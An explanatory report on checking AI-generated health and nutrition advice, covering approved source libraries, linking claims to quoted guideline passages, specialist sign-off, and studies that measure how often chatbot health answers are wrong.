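# Source attribution and specialist review of AI-generated health and nutrition content

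## What has to be checked before health content is released

A health assistant is software that uses a language model to answer health questions or write health plans for the public or for patients. ChatGPT is one when someone asks it about a rash, and so is an app that only writes diets. The operator can apply two safeguards before the user sees the text. Source attribution ties each statement to a passage in a vetted document, such as a clinical guideline. In specialist review, a qualified person, such as a physician, pharmacist or dietitian, reads the text and approves it. The two safeguards catch different errors, and an operator can use both.

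Many people already use these products. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The best-known figure for diet comes from the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *New survey signals national nutrition crisis as misinformation outpaces evidence based care*, which reports that one in three people have used an AI tool to make a nutrition or weight-loss plan, typically without consulting a credentialed expert. That figure calls for some caution because the Academy is the dietitians' own association and published it in a campaign promoting its members' expertise. West Health (2026), which surveyed more than 5,500 US adults with Gallup in late 2025, found that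 only one in four had used AI for health information or advice of any kind.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or part of a word, is after a given text. To answer a question, the program starts with the question, computes these probabilities, selects one of the more probable words or parts of words, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

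The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. In CNA Lifestyle's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, Nick Tiller, who researches health misinformation at the Lundquist Institute in California, says the existing writing includes books, websites, scientific studies, social media posts and Reddit threads, and that some of it is contradictory or wrong.

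The procedure that generates the text does not check sentences against the facts. "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours" and "no more than twelve tablets in 24 hours" have the same grammar and calm tone. If the training text repeats the correct figure thousands of times, the model will most likely reproduce it, which partly explains why chatbots do well on common questions. If the training text is thin or contradictory, the model still produces an equally smooth sentence. A pharmacist who isn't sure will usually sound unsure, but readers of generated text don't get that signal. The commentary *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* repeats an earlier warning that people can mistake this fluency for authority.

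In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to it before the model starts writing. If the added text contains the right dosing line, the model's most likely continuation is an answer with the right dose. Many chatbots now do a version of this with web search, as Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, points out in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

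A web search can return almost anything. A health assistant can instead retrieve from a closed library of documents that the operator has approved under stated criteria. These can include clinical guidelines and the patient leaflets that come with medicines, whose wording a medicines regulator has approved. The model can still merge two passages, drop a condition, or add something from its training that no passage contains. Retrieval therefore reduces errors, but it doesn't make the finished text safe to release unread.

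### How often unchecked answers go wrong

The most widely reported measurement from 2026 is an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, published in BMJ Open in April. In February 2025, the team asked five standalone chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250. Two experts per topic rated the answers against criteria set in advance. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly steer a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance.

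By that standard, 49.6% of the answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Of the five topics, nutrition had the worst answers and vaccines the best. In the CNA Lifestyle article, Tiller reports that 72% of the 50 nutrition answers were rated ineffective or harmful if followed. The products refused to answer only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. When the team asked for scientific references, the median reference was 40% complete, and no product gave a fully accurate list.

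Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers (19.6% of 250), according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, BMJ Group's summary of a study it published. Closed questions often had one correct answer, while open-ended ones typically called for a list of suggestions. This is a concern for diet planning, because requests such as "write me a week of meals" are very open-ended.

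The researchers wrote their questions to push the products towards misinformation or bad advice, and they concede that this may have inflated the rate, so "about half" may not apply to ordinary use. Tiller's defence, reported by HealthDay (2026), is that real people ask loaded questions too. Somebody who already believes in raw milk, for example, will search in words that assume its benefits. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how common such questions are. The ranking of topics is also less reliable than it seems, since it depends on which ten questions the team happened to write for each. The products date from early 2025, and Tiller thinks that newer models probably do better, though he doubts that all the problems have gone.

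Another study found lower rates with more ordinary questions. Draelos and colleagues, whose results appear in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, used patients' requests for medical advice. Depending on the model, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. The audit's 50% is best read as the rate for hard, leading questions put to products of early 2025. Even a 5% rate of unsafe answers would be far too high for diet plans or dosing instructions released without anyone reading them first.

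The BMJ Group release on the audit describes 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic, but ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic to either degree. ScienceAlert is almost certainly right. The paper's abstract puts Grok's number of highly problematic answers about two standard deviations above chance, which implies roughly 15 or 16 such answers, and 29 would be much further above chance.

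### Three questions about a cited statement

Checking starts with splitting the text into claims, which are statements that can each be checked separately. "Vegans need a vitamin B12 supplement, and 10 micrograms a day is enough" contains two claims, and the dose could be wrong even if vegans do need a supplement. Attribution then links each claim to the specific source passage meant to support it.

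Even when a claim links to a source, reviewers have to check whether the source exists and is approved, whether the cited passage supports the claim, and whether the advice suits the person receiving it. People often treat the link as proof of all three.

Checking that a cited source exists is the easy part, at least with a closed library, because software can look up the document and confirm that it is there and still current. With general chatbots, there is no guarantee that a cited source exists. The rosacea evaluation found that ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still invented references, while *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links, only some that had stopped working.

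A passage supports a claim only when the passage, read alone, establishes every part of it. A guideline sentence about adults does not support a claim about everyone, and "may reduce blood pressure" does not support "reduces blood pressure". A person or another piece of software has to compare the passage with the claim, because a lookup cannot determine whether one supports the other.

Whether an answer is suitable depends on facts about the person asking that no library contains. Suppose an approved leaflet for 500 mg paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the United States) contains a line allowing adults up to eight tablets in 24 hours. A woman with flu asks how much she can take, and the assistant gives that limit with a link to the line. The leaflet is genuine and the line fully supports the claim. But she is already drinking four sachets a day of a flu remedy, each containing 1,000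 mg of paracetamol. Eight tablets would add another 4,000 mg, bringing her to twice the daily maximum, enough to risk serious liver damage. Leaflets of this kind normally carry a warning against combining paracetamol products, but it is in a different paragraph, which the answer did not cite.

CNA Lifestyle reports a similar case, in which the chatbot cited no source. Alex Rawdin, a financial adviser, asked a chatbot called Tomo for help losing weight and followed the ketogenic diet (high in fat, low in carbohydrate) it gave him. Several weeks in, he remembered that he had kidney stones and that his doctor had told him to limit animal protein. The chatbot advised him to stop the diet only after he told it this. He wished it had asked about his medical history first. Nobody can check advice against information that was never collected, so checking whether advice suits a user begins with the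 questions the assistant asks.

The right nutrition advice can depend on many facts. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a comparison of chatbot answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, lists several, including laboratory values, pregnancy, existing disease and whether the user's country fortifies its food.

Claim-by-claim checking also tends to miss one kind of error altogether, which the researchers on Tiller's team call false balance, according to HealthDay. When they asked chatbots about alternatives to chemotherapy, the answers often included the correct statement that these were unproven, but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some even pointed to clinics that sell them. An operator could conceivably find a supporting passage for every sentence in such an answer. The selection and weighting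 of the claims mislead the reader, and judging those takes someone who knows the field and reads the whole answer.

### Which products leave time for a reader

Whether a specialist can step in depends on what the assistant delivers. An immediate chat answer appears within seconds, and speed is much of the reason people want it. Getting information quickly was the most common of the eight reasons in the Pew Research Center survey, at 28% of adults. In the Gallup survey that AP describes, about four in ten recent users wanted help outside normal business hours. Having a dietitian read each answer before release would remove both advantages. Specialists can still vet the library and write standard answers beforehand, or read samples of the logs afterwards. But nobody qualified will have read the specific answer before the user acts on it, so most of the checking has to be automated.

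When a meal plan is delivered later, a specialist can read the whole document, correct it and approve it first, and someone who orders a week of meals can usually wait until tomorrow. Operators choose whether to add this delay, and most people who make diet plans with chatbots today don't experience one. Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old vegan in the same CNA Lifestyle article, was delighted by how quickly ChatGPT produced menus, grocery lists and preparation instructions. Operators that add a day's wait for review are competing with that speed. They also have to decide what happens when a user opens a chat about the approved plan and asks to replace the fish, because the replacement is new text that nobody has reviewed.

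### The order of work

Institutions that deploy chatbots for patients need source grounding, version control and human review, according to the review article *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. For a plan delivered later, these fit into a sequence of six steps:

1. Choose the sources. The operator decides which guidelines, leaflets and other documents enter the library, and removes them when they go out of date.
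2. Link the claims. Each claim in the draft gets a link to a particular passage. A link to a whole document is of little use to anyone who has to check it.
3. Test the support. A person or a program reads each passage against its claim, and claims that fail are rewritten or cut.
4. Review. A specialist, meaning a person whose licence, registration or certification covers the advice in question, reads the whole text together with the facts about the user. This is where suitability, omissions and false balance come up.
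5. Sign off. The specialist records a decision to release one particular version of the text. If anybody changes a portion size afterwards, the sign-off no longer covers it.
6. Tell the user which sources stand behind the advice and whether a specialist has reviewed it. Where the user also sees the specialist's name and qualification, this is a named sign-off.

References are checked before specialist review, mostly because specialists' time is the scarcest resource in the process. A dietitian who has to hunt for invented references has less time for clinical questions such as kidney stones. Sign-off has to come after every change to the text, so that it covers the version being released. Some errors will still get through, and the residual error rate is the share of released texts that contain at least one.

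## Choosing the approved sources and keeping them current

How far an approved source can be trusted depends on who approved it. Medicine leaflets go through the strictest approval. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company cannot market a medicine until a regulator has agreed the wording of its leaflet, and it needs permission to change that wording. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves the patient leaflets that come with some medicines, but not the information sheets that many pharmacies print themselves. An American operator has to check which kind of document it has before treating it as approved.

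Professional societies and public bodies write clinical guidelines. Public bodies also set nutrient reference values, which are daily amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals for people of a given age and sex. Each value has to be read with its definition. In the United States, the recommended magnesium intake for adult men is at least 400 milligrams a day, while the upper limit of 350 covers only magnesium from supplements and medicines. A program that copied the numbers without the definitions would warn men against a normal diet.

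An operator can also rely on its own editors. A health publisher can have doctors review its articles and then use its archive as the library. The archive covers many everyday questions that no guideline addresses, but the company that vouches for the text also sells the product.

The word "leaflet" can mislead here. Professional societies write patient leaflets too, usually about conditions and operations, and no regulator has approved those.

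### What a recommendation and a leaflet contain

A guideline can run to hundreds of pages, but usually a single recommendation in it supports a given claim. Each recommendation has a population, an action, a strength and a grade for the quality of the evidence. In its 2024 guideline, the international kidney body KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) suggests that adults with chronic kidney disease at stages 3 to 5 (moderately to severely reduced kidney function) keep to 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, and grades this 2C. The 2 marks a weak recommendation, meaning that different choices will suit different patients, and the C marks low-quality evidence on a scale from A to D.

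An assistant that reworded this recommendation as "kidney patients must limit protein" would omit which patients it applies to and misstate how strong it is. Someone on dialysis, who generally needs more protein than it recommends, could come to harm by following the reworded version.

European medicine leaflets follow a fixed order: what the medicine is for, what to know before taking it, how to take it, possible side effects, storage, and pack contents. They also give the date of the last revision. The dose is in the third part, while the warnings about other medicines, pregnancy and existing illness are in the second, so a search can fetch one without the other, as in the paracetamol example. The operator can prevent this by storing the two parts so that the software always fetches them together. The operator also needs the leaflet for the exact product, since two strengths of one medicine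 can have different instructions.

### Admitting a document

In *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, Boie, Glastetter and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a library. The team, from Pfizer's German company and academic medicine, listed twelve recognised German-language bodies, mostly medical societies. It collected their documents on breast cancer and related subjects such as nutrition and bone health, then removed drafts and anything marked as expired. Two authors checked these markings, and a senior breast cancer expert and a patients' group reviewed the selection. Thirteen documents remained, totalling 3,110 pages.

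For each document, the operator needs a record that software can search. The main German breast cancer guideline from that library could have an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | German Cancer Society and partner bodies | Admitting a similar document from somebody else |
| Country | Germany | Giving users another country's brand names or insurance rules |
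| Version | Long version 4.4, register number 032-045OL | Linking a claim to a passage that no longer exists |
| Date | June 2021 | Missing treatments that arrived later |
| Population | People with breast cancer or having checks for it; written for clinicians | Applying the advice to the wrong people |
| Licence | Terms for copying and displaying passages | Having to remove the document after launch |

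The library was still out of date after the check for expiry marks. It held breast cancer recommendations from January 2018 and a 2015 guideline on nutrition in cancer. When the team put 104 real patients' questions to GPT-4 with this library attached, the breast cancer expert rated 91 answers correct and six potentially harmful. One of the six repeated an outdated statement from a source document about insurance cover for gene expression testing. Another left out information that premenopausal women need about the drug abemaciclib, probably because the 2018 and 2021 guidelines had no data on its use in early breast cancer.

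An issuer sets a guideline's expiry date to plan its own next revision, but new drugs can arrive years before that date. The operator therefore needs someone to check each guideline every few months against new drug approvals and safety warnings.

The software must also be able to find what the documents contain. Boie and colleagues found eight cases in which the library held the missing information but the search had not retrieved it, probably because it was in tables, figures or graded lists. A few trial searches before a document is added to the library would reveal this problem, and someone can then rewrite the important tables as sentences.

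### Which source takes precedence

One current guideline may not be enough, as a case from Germany shows. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built ten chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases. Each chatbot's library contained only the latest valid German guideline for its disease. One chatbot answered that no JAK inhibitor, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. That matched the guideline, but regulators had since approved two such drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, as one user pointed out in feedback.

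The chatbot had no medicine leaflets, so nothing in its library contradicted the guideline. If it had held both, the operator would have needed a rule for choosing between them. A single ranking of issuers works badly, because a regulator is the authority on whether a medicine has approval but not on whether a patient should try exercise first. It makes more sense to set the order by type of question:

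- For a medicine's dose, warnings or approval status, use the regulator's current text for that product in the user's country.
- For treating or eating with a diagnosed condition, use the current national guideline for that condition.
- For general healthy eating, use the national dietary guidelines and nutrient reference values.
- Use editors' articles only where none of these covers the question.

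Two further rules settle many of the remaining cases. A new version of a document replaces the old one, but a newer document from a different issuer does not automatically take precedence. Advice for a specific population takes precedence over general advice, so a kidney guideline overrides general protein advice for a kidney patient. When a person has two conditions whose guidelines conflict, the case needs a specialist's judgement.

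### When a guideline changes a number

US federal advice on protein, for example, changed in January 2026 with the new edition of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, which the government revises every five years. The advice had long been based on 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, and the new edition raised the target to between 1.2 and 1.6 grams. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is a rise from 56 grams a day to between 84 and 112.

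Suppose an operator bases its general diet advice on these guidelines and decides to adopt the new figure. If it has recorded which passage and version each claim rests on, it can list every stored text linked to the old edition. Four kinds of text need different treatment:

- A standard answer to "how much protein do I need?" gives 56 grams. The claim rests directly on the changed line, so an editor rewrites it and a specialist signs off the new wording.
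- A week of menus for a healthy 70-kilogram man never mentions protein, but the software sized the portions to reach 56 grams. A search for linked claims will miss it unless the operator also stored the target behind the plan. A specialist has to review the whole plan again, and the operator has to decide whether to contact the man who is using it. A higher protein target can probably wait for his next visit. A lower maximum dose of a medicine could not.
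- An answer about saturated fat cites the limit of 10% of calories. The new edition keeps that limit, so somebody confirms the passage, moves the link and leaves the wording alone.
- A plan for a 70-kilogram woman with stage 4 kidney disease rests on the KDIGO recommendation, and its 56 grams should stay. The danger is that she asks a follow-up question and the search brings up the new general target, which is at least 50% higher. Someone should run a few such questions before the new edition goes live.

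The operator then removes the old edition from the search but archives a dated copy so it can later show what an earlier answer was based on.

The model may still produce the old figure from its training after the document has been removed from the library. Wilhelmi and colleagues instructed their chatbots to keep strictly to the guideline, but some answers still drew on the model's general knowledge. This is likely to happen with alcohol advice. The previous US guidelines set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women. The new ones advise people to limit alcohol without giving a number, according to Nutrition Insight's *Physicians Committee sues US government over food industry influence in dietary guidelines*. An assistant that finds no number could easily supply the old one. Software that checks new answers against a list of retired figures would catch many of these errors.

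### What assistants limited to such libraries achieved

The most direct test compared the same model with and without a library. In *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, Moureau, Davis and Hong (2025) gave one version of ChatGPT the International Urogynecological Association's patient leaflets, which cover problems such as incontinence and prolapse. They put ten common patient questions to this version and the standard one. Six specialists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, usefulness and sources, for a maximum total of 30.

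The median total was 22 with the leaflets and 16 without. The raters, who did not know which version was which, preferred the one with leaflets in 81% of cases. Much of the gap came from the score for sources, where the medians were 5 and 2. Without that item, the median totals were 18 and 14.5. The median for accuracy rose from 3 to 4 with the leaflets. The gain is real, but these results probably overstate it, because the team took the topics of its ten questions from the leaflets, and real patients also ask about things the leaflets leave out.

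Such patients used the German rheumatology chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, people recruited through 13 centres and patient organisations received 6,291 answers. Users rated 42.5% of the answers and liked 92.9% of those, but only 67.3% of the 602 who completed a questionnaire found the answers trustworthy. The study had no comparison chatbot, so it cannot show what the guidelines added.

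A second language model graded every answer, using instructions that the team had refined with two rheumatologists' ratings of 100 answers. It rated 79.1% fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% (about 377 answers) incorrect. The team defined "incorrect" as a major error with potential for harm, which is hard to reconcile with the same grader flagging only 11 answers as potentially unsafe. The two rheumatologists agreed on just one of those 11, but they did not review all the other answers, so the very low unsafe rate is weak evidence that the answers were safe.

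The grader judged only 45.0% of answers fully consistent with the retrieved guideline passages, although its agreement with a rheumatologist on this measure was weak. The chatbots declined 263 questions, including 45 they could have answered from the guidelines. Most of the other refusals were due to gaps in the library. A narrow library is easier to keep current, but it leaves more people without an answer, and some of them will go back to a general chatbot.

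A broader library has gaps too. *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot* (Baur, Ansorg and colleagues, 2025) describes an orthopaedic chatbot that draws on 899 German documents, including guidelines and articles licensed from the orthopaedic surgeons' professional association. Thirty doctors, medical students and lay people in total gave 12 of its answers an average of 4.55 out of 5 for accuracy. That average is weak evidence of medical accuracy, because lay people can't reliably judge it and the team did not report the doctors' ratings separately.

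The team also ran an automated test with 100 questions that GPT-4o had written from the library. Faithfulness, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved passages, averaged 0.853. Results were worst for hip questions. Two of the three on hip tendinitis, both about how to tell it from similar conditions, scored zero for relevance. Gaps like this don't show in the average, so an operator should check results by topic before deciding which questions its assistant may answer. This study had no comparison chatbot either. The professional association put the assistant on its public website in October 2024, and it had handled 9,514 interactions by June 2025.

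Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the only randomised trial among these evaluations, reported in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*. They assigned 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals to one of two chatbots or to standard care for four weeks. Both chatbots used the same model and library of kidney guidelines, but one also used the patient's laboratory results, illnesses and medicines. When asked about bananas, which are high in potassium, the general chatbot advised limiting them in kidney disease, while the personalised one first asked for the patient's latest potassium level if it didn't have one.

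The main outcome was how much more information patients felt they needed, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). Among the 42 who finished, the averages for diet were 2.93 with the personalised chatbot, 3.86 with the general one and 3.57 with standard care. Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant, but with 14 people in each group the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit over standard care. There is some evidence here that a guideline library helped these patients more when combined with facts about the person, but none that it helped on its own.

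Even that result needs checking, because in both chatbot groups the scores for medicine questions have the same average and spread, to two decimal places, as the scores for diet questions. The researchers say patients tended to rate the two alike, but similar ratings don't normally produce identical averages and spreads in two separate groups. Only the raw data could show why they match. The trial also measured how informed people felt, which can improve even when the answers are wrong.

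### Healthline AI, a publisher's own library

On 4 June 2026, Fullspan Health (2026) launched Healthline AI, a chatbot on the health website Healthline. The company says the chatbot draws only on medically reviewed content from the company's own sites, which also include Healthgrades, Medical News Today and Psych Central. The chatbot began with type 2 diabetes and was not available in California at launch.

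The operator's own editors approve the sources, and so far most of the evidence for this approach comes from the company. Fullspan Health says the product has clinical guardrails and is backed by more than two decades of editorial standards. It also reports that nearly 70% of respondents in its own consumer research expected to trust such a product more than ChatGPT. Respondents were judging an idea, so this result measures the reputation of the Healthline name. The launch announcement contains no test of accuracy.

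Fierce Healthcare's *Fullspan Health’s AI agent sees strong early traction with 1.1M views* adds usage figures, again from the company. About three-quarters of people who open the tool ask it a question, and 7% of sessions lead to a next step, usually towards finding a provider or care. An operator may find these figures encouraging, but they don't measure whether the answers were right.

The publisher's commercial interests matter because its editors control what enters the library. The announcement offers drug companies and health systems placement when people are looking for health guidance. According to EMARKETER's *Health publisher adds AI agent to counter declining website traffic*, the chatbot is also a response to falling visits. This does not show that the articles are biased, and a diabetes article that a doctor has reviewed is probably better than a random search result. But the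 publisher sells advertising beside the content it approves, which a regulator approving a leaflet does not do. A publisher could narrow that difference by showing each article's reviewer, review date and underlying guideline, and by letting outsiders test the answers.

### When the official advice is in dispute

One objection is that official advice can be wrong, and the new Dietary Guidelines for Americans are a good test of this.

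The US health and agriculture departments normally base their dietary guidelines on a scientific report by a committee of 20 independent experts. In December 2024 the committee recommended eating more plant foods and getting more protein from plants than from animals. The departments largely set this advice aside and relied on a separate review. On 19 August 2026, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine sued to have the resulting guidelines withdrawn. The group alleges that eight of the nine panel members behind that review had ties to the meat, dairy, egg, pork or low-carbohydrate industries, Nutrition Insight reports.

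These are allegations in a complaint, and the plaintiff campaigns for plant-based diets. But the criticism of the method has wider support. In March, over 200 doctors and nutrition researchers objected in an open letter that most of the new reviews were narrative reviews, largely by a single author, according to Plant Based News' *US Doctors' Group Files Lawsuit Over ‘Industry-Influenced Dietary Guidelines’* (2026). The author of a narrative review chooses which studies to discuss without searching systematically, which makes it easier to leave out inconvenient ones. In *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026), the American Society for Nutrition, which supports the broad eating pattern, also objected to the departure from the established process.

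The government presents the guidelines as the most significant reform of nutrition policy in decades, built around a simple message to eat real food. People who dislike parts of the guidelines still support much of the content. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2026) backs the advice on fruit, vegetables, whole grains, added sugars and highly processed foods. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, calls the two main messages excellent but the protein advice unsubstantiated. The American Heart Association's own 2026 guidance favours plant protein over meat, which contradicts part of the federal advice. However, ArcaMax reports that both the association and the health department stressed their shared aims when journalists asked.

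The worst problem for a health assistant may be that the document's advice is inconsistent. The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, a commentary from Harvard's school of public health, points out that the new food pyramid gives prominence to steak, butter and full-fat milk, while the text keeps saturated fat below 10% of calories. On a 2,000-calorie diet, that limit is about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost none for steak. An assistant could cite an official source for each food and still produce a day's menu that exceeds the official limit.

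If operators dropped official guidelines whenever they disagreed with them, "approved" would come to mean little more than "agrees with us", and users would have no outside standard to hold an assistant to. Approving these guidelines in full because they are official is no better, since the protein target would then enter meal plans with the same standing as advice that almost nobody disputes.

It is more practical to approve the document one recommendation at a time. The saturated fat limit and the advice on added sugars can go in as they are. The protein target can go in with a note that experts dispute it. The assistant would then give it alongside the older figure of 0.8 grams, which is still the US reference value, and a dietitian would decide which to use in a plan. The operator should write down its reasons, because users and reviewers may reasonably disagree with them.

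Careful records matter even more during a dispute like this. Green Queen's *Less Meat, More Plants* (2026) describes an "uncompromised" version of the guidelines published by two campaign groups, and a program that collects documents by title could admit that version instead of the official one. The lawsuit seeks a court order withdrawing the official version. If it succeeds, every operator using the guidelines will need to find the answers and plans based on them, and an operator that has kept its links and version numbers could list them within minutes.

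## Linking each claim to a passage in a source

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University describe a detailed procedure for attaching an exact quotation from the source to every claim. They built a system that answers clinicians' questions from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, then used it to compare fourteen language models. An assistant for the public can follow the same steps but needs stricter rules at several points.

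### Splitting and searching the library

Software has to split long documents into pieces before it can search them. Splitting every few hundred words is easy, but it can separate a dose from the heading that gives the age group. Zhang and colleagues split each guideline by its table of contents and stored every section with its number, title and chapter. One section of the blood pressure guideline is titled "Hypertensive Emergencies and Severe Hypertension in Nonpregnant and Nonstroke Patients". If the software stored that section without its title, an assistant could offer its advice to a pregnant woman.

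*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for research papers that repeats the section and subsection titles at the top of every piece of text and never splits a table. For a medicine leaflet, the lines to repeat are the product's name and strength and the age group printed above each dose.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o transcribe every table and figure into text. That makes tables searchable, which would help with the gaps Boie and colleagues found in their breast cancer library. But a quotation from a transcribed table comes from text a model wrote, so someone should compare the transcribed dose tables with the originals before the library goes live.

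For retrieval, a model read short summaries of all the sections and selected the relevant ones. The team tested this on 222 questions, each written by a model from one known section. The method returned that section for 91.9% of the questions, selecting 4.2 sections per question on average. A conventional search for matching words found it for 72.5% when it could return five sections. Real patients ask vaguer questions than these, so an operator should expect retrieval to miss the right section more often, and the model can't quote a section that retrieval misses.

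### Writing the answer and dividing it into claims

This system's instructions require the model to write two or three short sentences based only on the retrieved sections. After each claim, the model adds a marker containing the section's identifier and a short quotation copied from it. Each sentence must make sense without the marker. An app can display the markers as small numbers that open the quotations. If the sections contain nothing relevant, the model's answer must state that.

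To check the answer, software records the position of each citation marker, removes the markers, and splits the text into sentences. It drops sentences that make no checkable claim, such as questions and introductory remarks. Each marker counts only for the claim just before it. If a model puts five markers in a row at the end of a paragraph, as one of the smaller models tended to do, most of the paragraph counts as unsourced.

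Zhang and colleagues stop at whole sentences, but one sentence can contain several claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, wrote an annotation guide for physicians that covers this problem. Its example is a sentence about metformin, a common diabetes medicine: "Metformin is first-line and reduces HbA1c by 1–1.5%". HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. The guide tells physicians to split the sentence in two:

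- Metformin is the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes.
- Metformin reduces HbA1c by 1 to 1.5%.

A guideline passage that recommends metformin as the first treatment supports the first claim but not the second. If the original sentence linked only to that passage, readers would assume that the figure came from the guideline too.

The second half of the original sentence has no subject, so whoever splits it must repeat "metformin". The guide requires every claim to make sense alone and to name the specific drug, condition or laboratory value. "If" clauses must be repeated too, so "If you have kidney disease, avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about alternatives" becomes two claims that each include "if you have kidney disease".

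A claim can also be split too much. One of the physicians' reference claims concerns apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors should halve its usual dose when a patient meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kilograms or less, and a raised creatinine level (a sign of weaker kidneys). The physicians kept this as one claim. Splitting it by criterion would produce "halve the dose for patients aged 80 or over", which is wrong.

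The operator can avoid much of this work by instructing the model to put one claim in each sentence. Shorter sentences also help. For all fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the quotations fully supported sentences of under 25 words more often than sentences of 35 words or more.

### Checking that the quotation is in the source

Ordinary software can do this check by searching the cited section for the quotation. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of match. An exact match has the same characters as the source. A normalised match may differ in capitals, spacing, types of dash and similar formatting. An elided match has an ellipsis in the middle, and the pieces on either side must appear in the section in the same order. If a quotation doesn't match, the software can prompt the model to copy it again. If the second attempt also fails, the claim counts as unsourced.

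A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. "Take more than 6 tablets in 24 hours" passes a normalised match against a leaflet that reads "Do not take more than 6 tablets in 24 hours", and "5 mg once a day" matches part of "2.5 mg once a day". An ellipsis can join the heading "Children aged 6 to 11" to the adult dose further down the page. Operators can prevent most of these errors by accepting only whole sentences and rejecting any ellipsis that crosses a heading. They still need to test separately whether a genuine, complete quotation supports the claim.

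### Four designs

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) sorts attribution methods by whether attribution happens before, during or after the writing. Four designs are practical for a health assistant.

A model can write each claim and its quotation in one pass, as in the Johns Hopkins system. The answer then arrives quickly, reads naturally and can take the user's circumstances into account. This approach depends on how precisely the model follows the formatting instructions (*C²-Cite*, 2026). Most current models can copy a real quotation nearly every time, but it often supports only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim instead of a short passage, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, but the quotations became 27% longer.

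**Selecting quotations first.** In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies out the passages that bear on the question before it writes anything, and software discards any passage it can't find in the documents. The model then groups the passages, one group per planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. With a smaller model that they ran themselves, the researchers also blocked any next word that would produce a phrase absent from the source, which prevents most misquotation.

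The study used Gemini Pro from December 2023 to compare a faster version of the select-first method, which combines planning and writing in one step, with a standard method that cites whole documents. When answering questions, both methods scored 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, and the select-first method was slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7). Raters judged 94.4% of the select-first sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for the standard method, and took 35 seconds instead of 59 to check an answer. But when summarising news articles, the select-first method had a lower support rate than the standard method (79.9% against 89.3%). Raters agreed only moderately well about support, so I would put more weight on the time saved than on the support rates.

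When a sentence lacked full support, the missing detail was often in a neighbouring sentence of the source. The model could see the text around the selected passages and sometimes drew on it. Extending the selected fragments to whole sentences raised an automated support score for question answering from 89.3 to 91.5, which is another reason to quote whole sentences. Selecting passages first took about 10 seconds per question, compared with 7 for the standard method, and 50 seconds per summary, compared with 9. Newer models run at different speeds, but selection is still an extra step. If a warning is not selected, the answer will probably omit it, even though every sentence in the answer has a source.

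One approach is for the model to write an answer first and for a second step to search for sources that support it. In a version that *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses for comparison, software splits the answer and the documents into sentences, then looks for source sentences with similar wording or meaning. Similarity is a poor guide to support, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" are very similar but have opposite meanings. The model may also have written the claim from its training, in which case the library may contain nothing that supports it.

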